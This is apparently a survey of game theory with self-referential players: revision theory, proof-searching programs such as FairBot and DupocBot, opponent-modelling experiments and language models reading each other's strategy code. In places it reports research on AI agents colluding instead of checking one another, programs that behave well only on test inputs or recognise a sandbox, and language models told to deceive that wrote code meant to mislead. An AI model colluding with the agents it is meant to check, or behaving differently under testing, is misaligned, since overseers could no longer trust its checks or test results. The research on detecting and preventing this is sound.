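*A Rational Way of Playing* (Bruni and Sillari, 2018) extends Gupta's approach to games with ties by using an idea that the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975. Selten assumed that each player has a small probability of choosing any of its other actions by mistake. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for some choice of these probabilities, each player's strategy is still a best response to the other's play, mistakes included, and remains one as the probabilities shrink towards zero.

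Suppose the row player in the example intends to play Top but plays Bottom with probability δ. The column player then expects 2(1 − δ) + δ = 2 − δ from Middle and 2(1 − δ) = 2 − 2δ from Right. Middle is better however small δ is, so only (Top, Middle) is trembling-hand perfect. We can build this into revision by breaking ties in favor of the response that does better against at least one possible mistake and no worse against the others. Revision then changes (Top, Right) into (Top, Middle) and stops.

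Bruni and Sillari prove that, in two-player games, trembling-hand perfection is equivalent to a property they define in terms of revision. This extends Gupta's correspondence to a narrower kind of equilibrium in a wider class of games. The extra caution can be costly, however, as another of Bruni's examples shows:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

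Both (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right) are equilibria, but each player gets 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Top is safer than Bottom for the row player if the column player might choose Left by mistake, and Left is likewise safer for the column player. With the tie-breaking rule, every starting hypothesis leads to (Top, Left), which is worse for both players.

Sometimes different mistakes favour different responses. Suppose the row player intends to play Middle, against which the column player gets 5 from either Left or Right. Right gives the column player 2 and Left gives 0 if the row player slips and plays Top, but Left gives 7 and Right gives 6 if the slip is to Bottom. The tie-breaking rule therefore doesn't determine whether the column player should play Left or Right.

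In Roger Myerson's concept of proper equilibrium, players make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones. In this example, Top gives the row player 0 if the column player chooses Left and 8 if the column player chooses Right, while Bottom gives −2 or 3. Bottom is always the worse mistake and therefore the less likely one, so the column player should guard against Top by choosing Right. But if we change the −2 to 2, Bottom is worse than Top only if the column player chooses Right, so the column player can no longer use this simple comparison to decide which mistake to guard against.

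To cover all such games, Bruni and Sillari let players choose by a lexicographic rule that represents their expectations. Such a rule compares options by one criterion and uses the next only to break ties. For example, a column player who thought Bottom was the likelier mistake could use that expectation to break the tie in favour of Left.

### An argument for revision

In *An Application of Circular Definitions* (2003), Chapuis argues that the interdependence of players' decisions is the main obstacle to a satisfactory account of rational choice. He traces several paradoxes to this interdependence, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem. The economist Carl Kaysen had already pointed out the difficulty in a review of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

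Chapuis criticises two common responses because both restrict the idealised picture of a rational player. One is to assume that players might make mistakes, as Selten and Myerson do. Chapuis quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann as saying that these refinements "use irrationality to arrive at a strong form of rationality". The other, which Cristina Bicchieri defends, is to weaken the assumption of common knowledge of rationality. Under this assumption, all players are rational, all know that they are, all know that they all know it, and so on.

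A theory that works without mistakes is more general, because anyone who wants to study mistakes can write the probabilities of those mistakes into the game. Chapuis takes this point from John Hillas and Elon Kohlberg and also applies it to limits on common knowledge. Revision needs neither mistakes nor such limits, since the players apply the circular definition repeatedly. He doesn't claim that only revision has this advantage. *Common Reasoning in Games* (2011), for example, also finds that common knowledge of rationality leads to paradoxes in a standard model of players' beliefs, but resolves them by modelling what players can conclude from reasoning they share.

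Chapuis's argument is strongest for games with strict best responses. When there are ties, Bruni and Sillari bring mistakes back to break them. The circular definition also assumes that a player should respond to what would be rational for the other. It therefore doesn't cover how to play against someone who reasons badly, which Binmore wanted a theory of rational play to include.

### Whether players reason this way

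According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), epistemic game theory studies how assumptions about players' beliefs and rationality affect their choices. Revision, by contrast, starts from a hypothesis that nobody needs to believe. Bruni still presents revision as a formal version of the players' own reasoning, in which each thinks "if that is rational for the other player, then this is rational for me".

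This is plausible in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Commitment Game. A player who works through every hypothesis reaches the same answer each time, so they no longer need a hypothesis. In Alice and Bob's game, the answer depends on the hypothesis, and the theory has no rule for choosing which to start from. If Alice starts from "both like" and Bob from "both dislike", each finds a stable hypothesis at once, and they then give the site different ratings. Each has found a pair of choices that would be rational for both of them, but still doesn't know what the other will do.

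The alternating hypotheses are also hard to interpret as reasoning, because they occur only if we revise both actions at once. Suppose Alice likes a site, Bob dislikes it, and we revise Alice's action first. She changes to "dislike", which matches Bob's rating, and the hypothesis is stable. If we revise Bob's action first, they both end up liking the site. In matching pennies, by contrast, the actions cycle even if we revise them one at a time.

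One reply is that revision theory describes what a concept means, not how people think. Gupta and Belnap argue, in reply to critics, that even if psychologists found truth to be a basic concept in people's minds, this alone would not count against their theory of truth. A revision theory of rational choice can be defended the same way, but revision then classifies outcomes without explaining how a player reaches one. Bruni takes no position on whether rationality is really circular or only appears so in a simplified formal model.

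In games with strict best responses, we can also find the stable hypotheses without revision by checking whether each pair of actions is an equilibrium. Revision adds information about the other pairs, such as whether they lead to an equilibrium or go round in a cycle.

### Sequences that never settle

Contrary, from the diagonal argument, behaves like the sentence "this sentence is false", because supposing that it takes one action implies that it takes the other. Repeatedly revising the supposition therefore alternates between the two actions, whereas a reflective oracle gives each a probability of 1/2. Gupta considers the alternation part of the definition's meaning, but we can't use it to predict which action Contrary will take.

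In the matching pennies cycle, each player chooses heads in half of the hypotheses. This agrees with the mixed equilibrium only for some payoffs, so the cycle should not be read as an instruction to randomise. Suppose that A gets 3 for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and 0 otherwise, while B's payoffs stay the same. In the mixed equilibrium, B must now choose heads only a quarter of the time to keep A indifferent. But each player's best responses to heads and to tails have not changed, so the cycle is the same and B still chooses heads in half of the hypotheses.

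A cycle can still rule out some actions. If A could also throw the coin away, and doing so would lose more than any other choice, this action would disappear after the first revision and never return.

Other exclusions are harder to defend. Suppose A gets 1 for matching B's coin and 0 for not matching it, but can also decline to play and get 0.6. If A thinks heads and tails are equally likely, declining is best, because playing has an expected payoff of only 0.5. But every hypothesis assigns B a definite choice, and A could get 1 by matching it. So declining is not a best response to any hypothesis, and revision rules it out.

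## Programs that search for proofs about each other

Revision starts from a supposition about what the other player will do. A player that can read the other's program can instead try to prove what it will do, and cooperate only if it finds a proof. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that two such programs cooperate, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, built a general theory around the result. They call the program FairBot. It works as follows:

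1. Search for a proof that the opponent cooperates with this program.
2. If there is such a proof, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs and proofs through their Gödel numbers. In this first version the search has no length limit, so FairBot is an idealisation that nobody could run.

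If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Two FairBots are harder to analyze because each needs a proof about the other. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about a version with limited proof searches. All of them either expected the searches to reach their limits, so that both programs defect, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

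### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for the statement that φ has a proof in PA, and PA ⊢ φ for the fact that PA proves φ. Martin Löb proved the following theorem in 1955:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

If PA can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", it can also prove φ itself. This is surprising because the condition seems safe to assert. Critch's example is the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If PA could prove "if the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis.

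The proof of the theorem uses self-reference, as Howard's program did:

1. There is a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ", or □ψ → φ.
2. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then □ψ → φ has one too. So does □ψ, because PA can check the proof of ψ. Together these give a proof of φ. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, PA proves □φ → φ. It therefore proves □ψ → φ.
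4. This is equivalent to ψ, so PA has now proved ψ.
5. Since ψ has a proof, PA also proves □ψ. With step 3, this gives φ.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If B has a proof, the first program finds it and cooperates, so □B → A. Similarly, □A → B. Both follow from the programs' instructions, so PA proves them.
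2. If "A and B" has a proof, then A and B each have one, and both programs cooperate. PA therefore proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), where ∧ means "and".
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.
4. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

The same argument does not prove that both defect, because it fails at the second step. FairBot defects only if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates. A proof that the opponent defects rules out a proof that it cooperates only if PA is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency. So PA cannot prove "if there is a proof that both defect, then both defect".

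Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. A player who submits a different program gets at most 3 if that program cooperates, and 1 if it defects.

### Why inductive rules give a different answer

FairBot seems to follow the rule of mutual copying, yet the inductive reading of that rule had neither player cooperating. The two definitions differ in one symbol:

| Players | First player | Second player |
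|---|---|---|
| Mutual copying | A if B | B if A |
| Two FairBots | A if □B | B if □A |

The copying rules have no starting case, so an inductive definition leaves out both A and B. FairBot's rule requires a *proof* of B, and a proof can start from the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) and use facts about what PA can prove.

The theorems of PA are defined inductively, with the axioms as the starting cases and the rules of inference adding further theorems. So the finite proof that Löb's theorem guarantees gives A and B support that doesn't lead back to them. FairBot's cooperation therefore doesn't depend on switching to the greatest fixed point.

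The box also removes the choice between fixed points. Mutual copying has two, but Barasz and colleagues use a theorem of provability logic to show that a definition has only one solution if every reference to the defined statement is inside a box. (Here, two solutions count as the same if PA proves them equivalent.)

The wording of the rules still matters, though. Consider CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", which searches for a proof that its opponent defects. "Cooperate unless the other defects" and "cooperate if the other cooperates" are the same rule if players respond to actions. But two CupodBots both defect, by the same argument that makes two FairBots cooperate. Changing the wording also reversed the inductive verdict, but in the opposite direction:

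| The rules give conditions for | Inductive definition | Proof search |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| Defecting | Both cooperate | Both defect |

### Testing an opponent on a third program

Like the grounded program that stops at random, FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although defecting would give FairBot a payoff of 4. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it finds two proofs, one that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and one that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against CooperateBot.

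The second proof needs a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent.

PrudentBot belongs to a class that Barasz and colleagues define inductively. A program of rank 0 bases its action only on what it can prove about how the opponent treats it. A program of higher rank can also use proofs about how the opponent treats particular programs of lower rank. This resembles the hierarchies of levels, except that any two programs can play each other, whatever their ranks. A computer can work out what they do from their logical formulas alone.

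Unlike PrudentBot, a program of rank 0 cannot cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it. The program therefore has the same information about FairBot as about CooperateBot, and must cooperate with both.

No program in the class is best against every opponent. If two programs in the class ever act differently against the same member, some third member cooperates with one of the two and defects against the other. In games with several good outcomes, such as the Battle of the Sexes, players who use programs like FairBot still have to agree on one.

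### Limiting the length of proofs

Critch makes FairBot computable by limiting its search to proofs of at most k symbols. Later work calls this program DupocBot, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". If k is too small for any relevant proof, two DupocBots defect.

Critch proves a bounded version of Löb's theorem to show that they cooperate when k is large. Here □ₖφ means "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and p(k) is a statement about the number k. If the system proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The argument follows the five steps above while counting symbols. It works because the length of its proofs grows roughly with the number of digits in k, which is far smaller than k.

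The result extends to pairs of different programs. Suppose each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols that the other cooperates, where ℓ is the length of the other program. If G grows fast enough with ℓ, any two such programs with large enough values of k cooperate with each other.

Nobody knows how large k has to be in practice. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak proof system and two simple programs, then finding the smallest k at which they cooperate.

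### Building the theory in Lean

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong by hand, so *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the bounded theory in the proof assistant Lean. The goal is to learn when AI agents that are supposed to check one another might collude instead.

The programs are defined inductively, with ten constructors, or ways of building a program. The simplest constructor makes a program that always takes a given action. The constructor *search* takes a number k, a hypothesis and two smaller programs. It runs the first program if the hypothesis has a proof of at most k symbols, and the second if it doesn't. DupocBot, for example, searches for a proof of "my opponent cooperates with me", and cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Another constructor, *sim*, runs one program against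 another and uses the result to decide what to do next.

The hypotheses have an inductive definition too. The simplest hypotheses are that one program takes a certain action against another, or that two programs have identical texts. Further constructors build new hypotheses from existing ones using "not", "implies" and "has a proof of at most k symbols".

Since there are no other programs, proving a claim about all of them takes only one argument for each constructor, and Lean can check that no case is missing. Simulation complicates this, because a program can run its opponent, which is not one of its own parts. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each run a limited amount of "fuel". A program takes an action if it produces that action with some amount of fuel, and adding more fuel never changes the action. Lean can then check claims about a run step by step. Two programs that only run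 each other never produce an action, however much fuel they have.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch, Dennis and Russell asked in 2022 what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues answer this by swapping the two actions everywhere:

1. Their proof system represents the two actions by the numbers 0 and 1, but its axioms don't specify which action is which. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.
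2. If we swap the actions in a program, including in the hypothesis it searches for, its search succeeds exactly when the original search does. The new program then takes the opposite action. Duclaux and colleagues prove this for all their programs by checking each kind of step in a run.
3. The swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. The swapped match is therefore the original match with the players' places exchanged, so the two programs must take opposite actions.
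4. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k, and gives DupocBot 4 and CupodBot 0. If each program copied the other's action, their actions could not differ. Here CupodBot does cooperate, but there is no proof of that fact with at most k symbols, so DupocBot defects.

The answer applies to a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. If the system made one action easier to reason about, the swapped proof might be longer than the original and exceed the limit.

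The formalisation also corrected a published example, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch, Dennis and Russell had said that this program cooperates with CooperateBot, but when k is large it defects against everyone. If the statement has a proof, the program defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the whole statement is true. Löb's theorem then implies that the statement does have a proof, whatever the opponent does.

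### Results that remain conditional

The outcomes of some pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. CupodTrollBot, for example, searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot its search fails, so it cooperates. To prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, DupocBot has to prove, in at most k symbols, that a search through all proofs of at most k symbols fails.

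Such a proof cannot always fit within the length limit. Consider a program that cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself, and otherwise defects. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. Its search therefore fails, and it defects. Any proof that the search fails must be close to k symbols long or longer, because a few more steps would turn it into a proof that the program defects, which the search would have found if it fitted within the limit.

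For DupocBot and CupodTrollBot, nobody knows whether the required proof fits within the length limit. If it does, both cooperate when k is large; otherwise, DupocBot defects and gets 4. Showing that it fits would also show that the system can prove, in about n symbols, that no proof of at most n symbols leads to a contradiction. Whether such short proofs exist is an open question in logic.

Twelve programs form 78 pairings, including each program with itself. Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of them. For the other nine, proofs checked in Lean show how the outcome depends on the open question.

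The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. AI models wrote most of it, but Lean checks every proof, so readers mainly need to trust Lean, the logic library the formalisation uses, and ten basic definitions. About 96,000 of the lines support one step in the proof of Löb's theorem, in which the system proves that a proof exists. Critch thought it reasonable to expect the length of this new proof to be proportional to the length of the original. Duclaux and colleagues prove only a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 in the original proof's length. This is enough because the argument applies the step only to proofs much shorter than k.

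### When programs see only part of each other

Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, in which a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's exact text. The belief assigns a probability to each program in a known library, and it depends on which program the opponent submitted. If the belief always assigns probability 1 to the right program, this is an ordinary program game. If the belief is the same for every opponent, programs learn nothing about their opponents, and the game reduces to the original one.

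Given its belief about which opponent it faces, a program works out what it would do against each candidate. It cooperates if the candidates it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, a threshold that Duclaux and colleagues call the program's caution. Suppose DupocBot assigns a 70% probability to facing another DupocBot and 30% to facing DefectBot. It cooperates if α is 0.6 but not if α is 0.8. With α at 0.6, it may cooperate with a real DefectBot, so it is no longer safe from exploitation.

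The equilibrium outcomes depend on whether a player's beliefs reveal a change in the opponent's behaviour. Suppose each player could always replace its program with one that takes any action the player chooses but leaves the opponent's belief unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, if neither player randomises, the game then has the same equilibrium outcomes as the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect. Such a replacement is possible, for example, when a player only sees how a program behaves on certain test inputs, because the program can misbehave on all others. Alice faced the same problem in the trust game if Bobble's program could recognise the sandbox.

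### Experiments with partial transparency

The experiments use eight programs. Four are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, and the other four run the opponent against simple test programs. For instance, TitForTatBot runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. The payoffs in the experiments are all 1 lower than in the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far. This doesn't affect the players' incentives, so the figures here keep the earlier scale.

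With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups, in which both players cooperate with probability 1, 11/18 or 0. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. Otherwise, a player would submit unconditional cooperators or TitForTatBots so often that the opponent could get a payoff of more than 3 by submitting DefectBot, which exploits unconditional cooperators, or OBot, which exploits TitForTatBots.

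Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which a program becomes more common when it earns more than the average. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation when the long proofs in the conditional pairings were assumed not to fit. When they were assumed to fit, 959 populations reached full cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting at the end.

For partial transparency, they created beliefs that give more probability to programs similar to the real opponent. They measured similarity in two ways, by how often two programs act differently and by how many edits turn one program's code into the other's. The transparency level t is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the belief removes on average. They tested every level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, at different values of α. The lowest levels at which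 full cooperation was an equilibrium were:

| Caution α | Similar behaviour | Similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs need more transparency. When α is 1, they need full transparency, because anything less leaves some chance that the opponent is DefectBot.

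The change at each threshold is abrupt. With beliefs based on behaviour and α at 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection. At t = 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges, where they cycle and both players cooperate about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even at full transparency.

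The thresholds depend on a small library, on one way of forming beliefs, and on the assumption that the long proofs do not fit. If the long proofs do fit, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear at low transparency and disappear at intermediate transparency. Duclaux and colleagues do not prove that more transparency always helps, since it also changes each program's input and so may change how the program acts.

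### Proof search compared with simulation

The two methods overlap, because a record of a finished simulation is a proof of what the program did, but they require very different amounts of computation. A grounded program with ε = 0.1 runs nine simulations on average. DupocBot has to search through possible proofs, and their number grows exponentially with k. With 20 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁰ strings of length 100. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove what DupocBot's search would find without ever running it.

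In return, no opponent can exploit DupocBot, whereas a grounded program loses a little to one that always defects.

Both methods avoid the brittleness of comparing texts. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in some cases even if their proof systems contradict each other. DupocBot is less robust, because rewriting a program could make the shortest proof about it too long to find. For a grounded program, the rewritten program only has to behave the same way and finish. According to Levine, supporters of simulation consider it the more robust method.

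The difference matters most for programs that nobody can analyse, such as large neural networks, which a simulator can still run. DupocBot would find no proof that such an opponent cooperates, so it would defect even against one that always cooperated. CupodBot would find no proof of defection, so it would cooperate even with one that always defected.

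## Experiments on modelling an opponent

So far, players have mostly predicted each other by running code or proving theorems about it. In most experiments on opponent modelling, the players can do neither. They build a rough model of the opponent, often from its past moves, and reason only a few steps deep. This avoids a regress, but the predictions can be wrong. These experiments therefore show whether modelling an opponent helps, but they do not test the theorems about exact simulation.

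### Predicting the next move in rock-paper-scissors

In *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij had computer agents play the game repeatedly. The agents differ in their order of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. An order-0 agent only tracks the opponent's past moves. A higher-order agent imagines itself in the opponent's place and assumes that the opponent is one order lower. The orders resemble the levels in Appel's hierarchy, except that no agent sees its opponent's actual strategy.

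Suppose both players have mostly played rock so far:

| Order | What the agent assumes | Predicted move | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The opponent will keep playing rock | Rock | Paper |
| 1 | The opponent expects the agent to keep playing rock | Paper | Scissors |
| 2 | The opponent expects the agent to answer rock with paper | Scissors | Rock |
| 3 | The opponent expects the agent to play scissors, as an agent of order 1 would | Rock | Paper |

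Psychologists call this simulation too, but the agent runs its own decision procedure from the opponent's position, not a copy of the opponent's. It even assumes that the opponent learns as fast as it does.

An agent does not know its opponent's order. It starts by playing like an agent of order 0 and keeps a confidence score for each higher order it can use. Each score falls when that order predicts the wrong move, and rises when it predicts the right move and no lower order does. Agents also randomise their moves. An agent that expects rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20% plays paper 50% of the time, scissors 30% and rock 20%.

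Each agent played 20 games in a row against an opponent exactly one order lower. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and the agent's score was its average. De Weerd and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of the two players' learning speeds, which range from 0 (never changing one's beliefs) to 1 (relying on the latest game alone). The results for rock-paper-scissors were:

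| Agent against opponent | Agent's average score |
|---|---|
| Order 1 against order 0 | Up to 0.9, and positive if the agent's learning speed is above 0.1 |
| Order 2 against order 1 | Similar, but the agent's learning speed must be above 0.15 |
| Order 3 against order 2 | Below 0.3 even in the best case |
| Order 4 against order 3 | Positive only for the faster learner |

The first two orders of modelling therefore help a player considerably, the third helps a little, and the fourth adds nothing. De Weerd and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in a bidding game. They suggest that people may find it hard to reason many steps deep because there is little to gain from it.

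De Weerd and colleagues tested whether order 3 agents do worse because there are only three moves. They tried a version with five moves in which each move loses to exactly one other, and the scores were almost the same. The scores changed much more in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, where each of the five moves loses to two others. The best score of an order 1 agent against an order 0 opponent fell from 0.9 to 0.3. They suggest that an agent with two equally good answers picks one at random, which makes it harder to predict. Nisan's hierarchy of beliefs had a similar difficulty with players who are indifferent between moves.

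Deeper modelling can also backfire. An order 3 agent with a learning speed of 1 loses on average to an opponent that never changes its beliefs, because it can mistake fixed random play for the reasoning of an order 2 player.

All these gains depend on the opponent's play having patterns. Against a player who picks each move at random with probability 1/3, every agent scores 0 on average, whatever its order. Exact simulation, as in matching pennies, does not have this limit.

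### Competing to make a deal

*Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) uses a trading game called Colored Trails, which mixes conflict with cooperation, whereas rock-paper-scissors is pure conflict. Three players stand at the centre of a board of coloured tiles, and each has a goal tile and four coloured chips. To move onto a tile, a player must give up a chip of the same colour. A player gets 50 points for reaching its goal, or loses 10 for each tile it falls short, and gets 5 for every unused chip.

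Two of the players, the allocator and the competitor, each propose a trade to the third, the responder. The responder accepts whichever offer helps it more, or neither if both would make it worse off. A proposer therefore has to offer something the responder wants while keeping as much as it can.

A proposer of order 0 learns only how often the responder has accepted each offer. A proposer of order 1 works out what each offer is worth to the responder and what the competitor is likely to propose. In one example, it expects the competitor to make an offer worth 55 points to the responder half the time, and an offer the responder would reject the other half. If it also offers the responder 55, it gets 75 points when it wins the deal, but it wins only three times in four, for an expected gain of 56.25. If it offers 60, it gets 70 points and is sure of the deal, so it does better by outbidding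 the competitor.

Agents had 1,000 games to learn from before one game that counted, and de Weerd and colleagues averaged the results over 5,000 runs. Against a competitor of order 0, the allocator's average gains were:

| Setting | Order 0 allocator | Order 1 allocator |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, chips and goals in every game | About 15 | 16.8 |
| New board, chips and goals in every game | 0 | 22.0 |

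The advantage is largest when the game keeps changing, because a player with a model of what others want can use it on a board it has never seen. But the comparison exaggerates how much modelling helps, because the order 0 agent learns about each of the 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) possible boards separately. On a new board, it asks for all the responder's chips, and the responder refuses. A simple learner that generalised across similar boards might do much better.

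Against a competitor that also models others, order 2 beats order 1 and order 3 beats order 2, but order 4 again brings no clear benefit. Much of the gain from modelling others goes to the responder. When both proposers are of order 0 and the board stays the same, each gains 15.0 on average and the responder gains 21.4. When both are of order 2, each proposer gains 14.4 and the responder gains 28.1. Each proposer needs to model the other to keep up, but when both do, neither gains more than if both had stayed at order 0.

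In an earlier version of the game, two players took turns making offers, and higher orders of modelling did not raise their scores. De Weerd and colleagues think this is partly because players who exchange several offers on one board can learn what the other will accept without modelling its reasoning. They also expect deep modelling to help less in cooperative games, where players want to be predictable.

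People do not seem to reason very deeply either. De Weerd and colleagues cite two estimates of the average number of steps of such reasoning that people use: 1.5 and about 0.5.

### Defending against a deeper modeller

A player that models others less deeply than its opponent does cannot represent what the opponent is planning, but it may still notice that something is wrong. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to design a defence.

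They test it in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money accordingly, and if it refuses, both get nothing. The receiver considers three kinds of sender:

- One makes random offers. The receiver cannot influence it, so it should accept whatever it gets.
- One tries to keep as much as possible but will settle for half.
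- One does the same but will settle for a tenth.

The last two kinds start with offers close to zero and raise them after a refusal, so the receiver should keep refusing until the offers stop improving.

A sender that can model the receiver exploits these beliefs. It starts with a fairly generous offer, which the receiver takes as a sign of a random sender, and then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so the low offers do not count against the receiver's belief that the sender is random, and the receiver keeps accepting. Alon and colleagues found that such a sender keeps between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on how much the sender insists on keeping.

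The defence adds two checks:

1. The receiver compares the pattern of offers with what each known kind of sender would typically produce. One method is to compress the list of offers with a standard program, since a repetitive list compresses better than a varied one.
2. It compares its total income with what it would expect from each kind of sender. Twelve random offers add up to about 6 on average, for example, whereas one offer of 0.5 followed by eleven of 0.1 adds up to only 1.6.

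If no known kind of sender passes both checks, the receiver concludes that its opponent is outside its model. It then stops acting on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to grim trigger, even if this lowers its own payoff.

The sender knows how the checks work and can foresee the punishment. It still pretends to be random, but it has to vary its offers and give away enough to keep the receiver's income within the expected range, which narrows the gap between the two players' incomes.

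The receiver gives up the play that the sender was exploiting, but it remains predictable. The sender changes its offers because it can predict how the receiver will respond to offers that are too low. As before, being simulated gives the receiver the power to commit, this time to a threat.

The defence has drawbacks. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings for the two checks, with 50 runs each. Under strict settings, the receiver sometimes punished senders that really were random, which lowered its own income. A sender that insisted on keeping half the money was willing to deal with the receiver only under lenient settings. Alon and colleagues report similar results for a zero-sum game in which only one player knows which of two payoff tables applies, and the less informed player falls back on the strategy that limits its worst possible loss.

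### Language models that read each other's programs

Players in program games have found it difficult to use each other's code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing programs was so unreliable in a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament instead gave programs a built-in way to simulate their opponents. In the paper's own game, players write their strategies in ordinary prose, and a language model interprets them.

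Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand an opponent's program. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. To check that the models were not relying on descriptive names, they also removed the comments and hid the names of the strategies, and then replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Some of the scores were:

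| Model (tested in 2025) | Original code | Strategy names hidden | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

These scores come from models that reasoned step by step. When Mistral Small had to answer immediately, it got only 40.2% of the yes-or-no questions right on the original code.

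This is prediction by reading, not by simulation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found the correct answers simply by running each program for ten rounds, and a player who could do the same would not need a language model's estimate. (Programs that make random choices are an exception, since another run may turn out differently. The models were also less accurate on these.)

Cooperation in the trust game is possible as long as Alice misses no more than one defector in six, so an error rate of 12% might be low enough. But the test used programs that were not written to mislead their readers, and Bobble would have a reason to disguise a program that defects.

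### What the models wrote

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. The models could rewrite their programs after every match, whereas the partial-transparency experiments of Duclaux and colleagues used a fixed set of programs. The models played ten matches of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and of the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets a point for any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour.

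Before each match, the models saw their opponent's previous program, and the new programs could read each other's current text during play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the models one of three goals: to maximise their score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so using deception where it helped. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the resulting strategies:

- Models with the cooperative goal mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program. They were also the main ones to copy parts of it.
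- Models with the deceptive goal made the most attempts to exploit a weakness, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead.
- Models that simply maximised their score mixed defence with exploitation.

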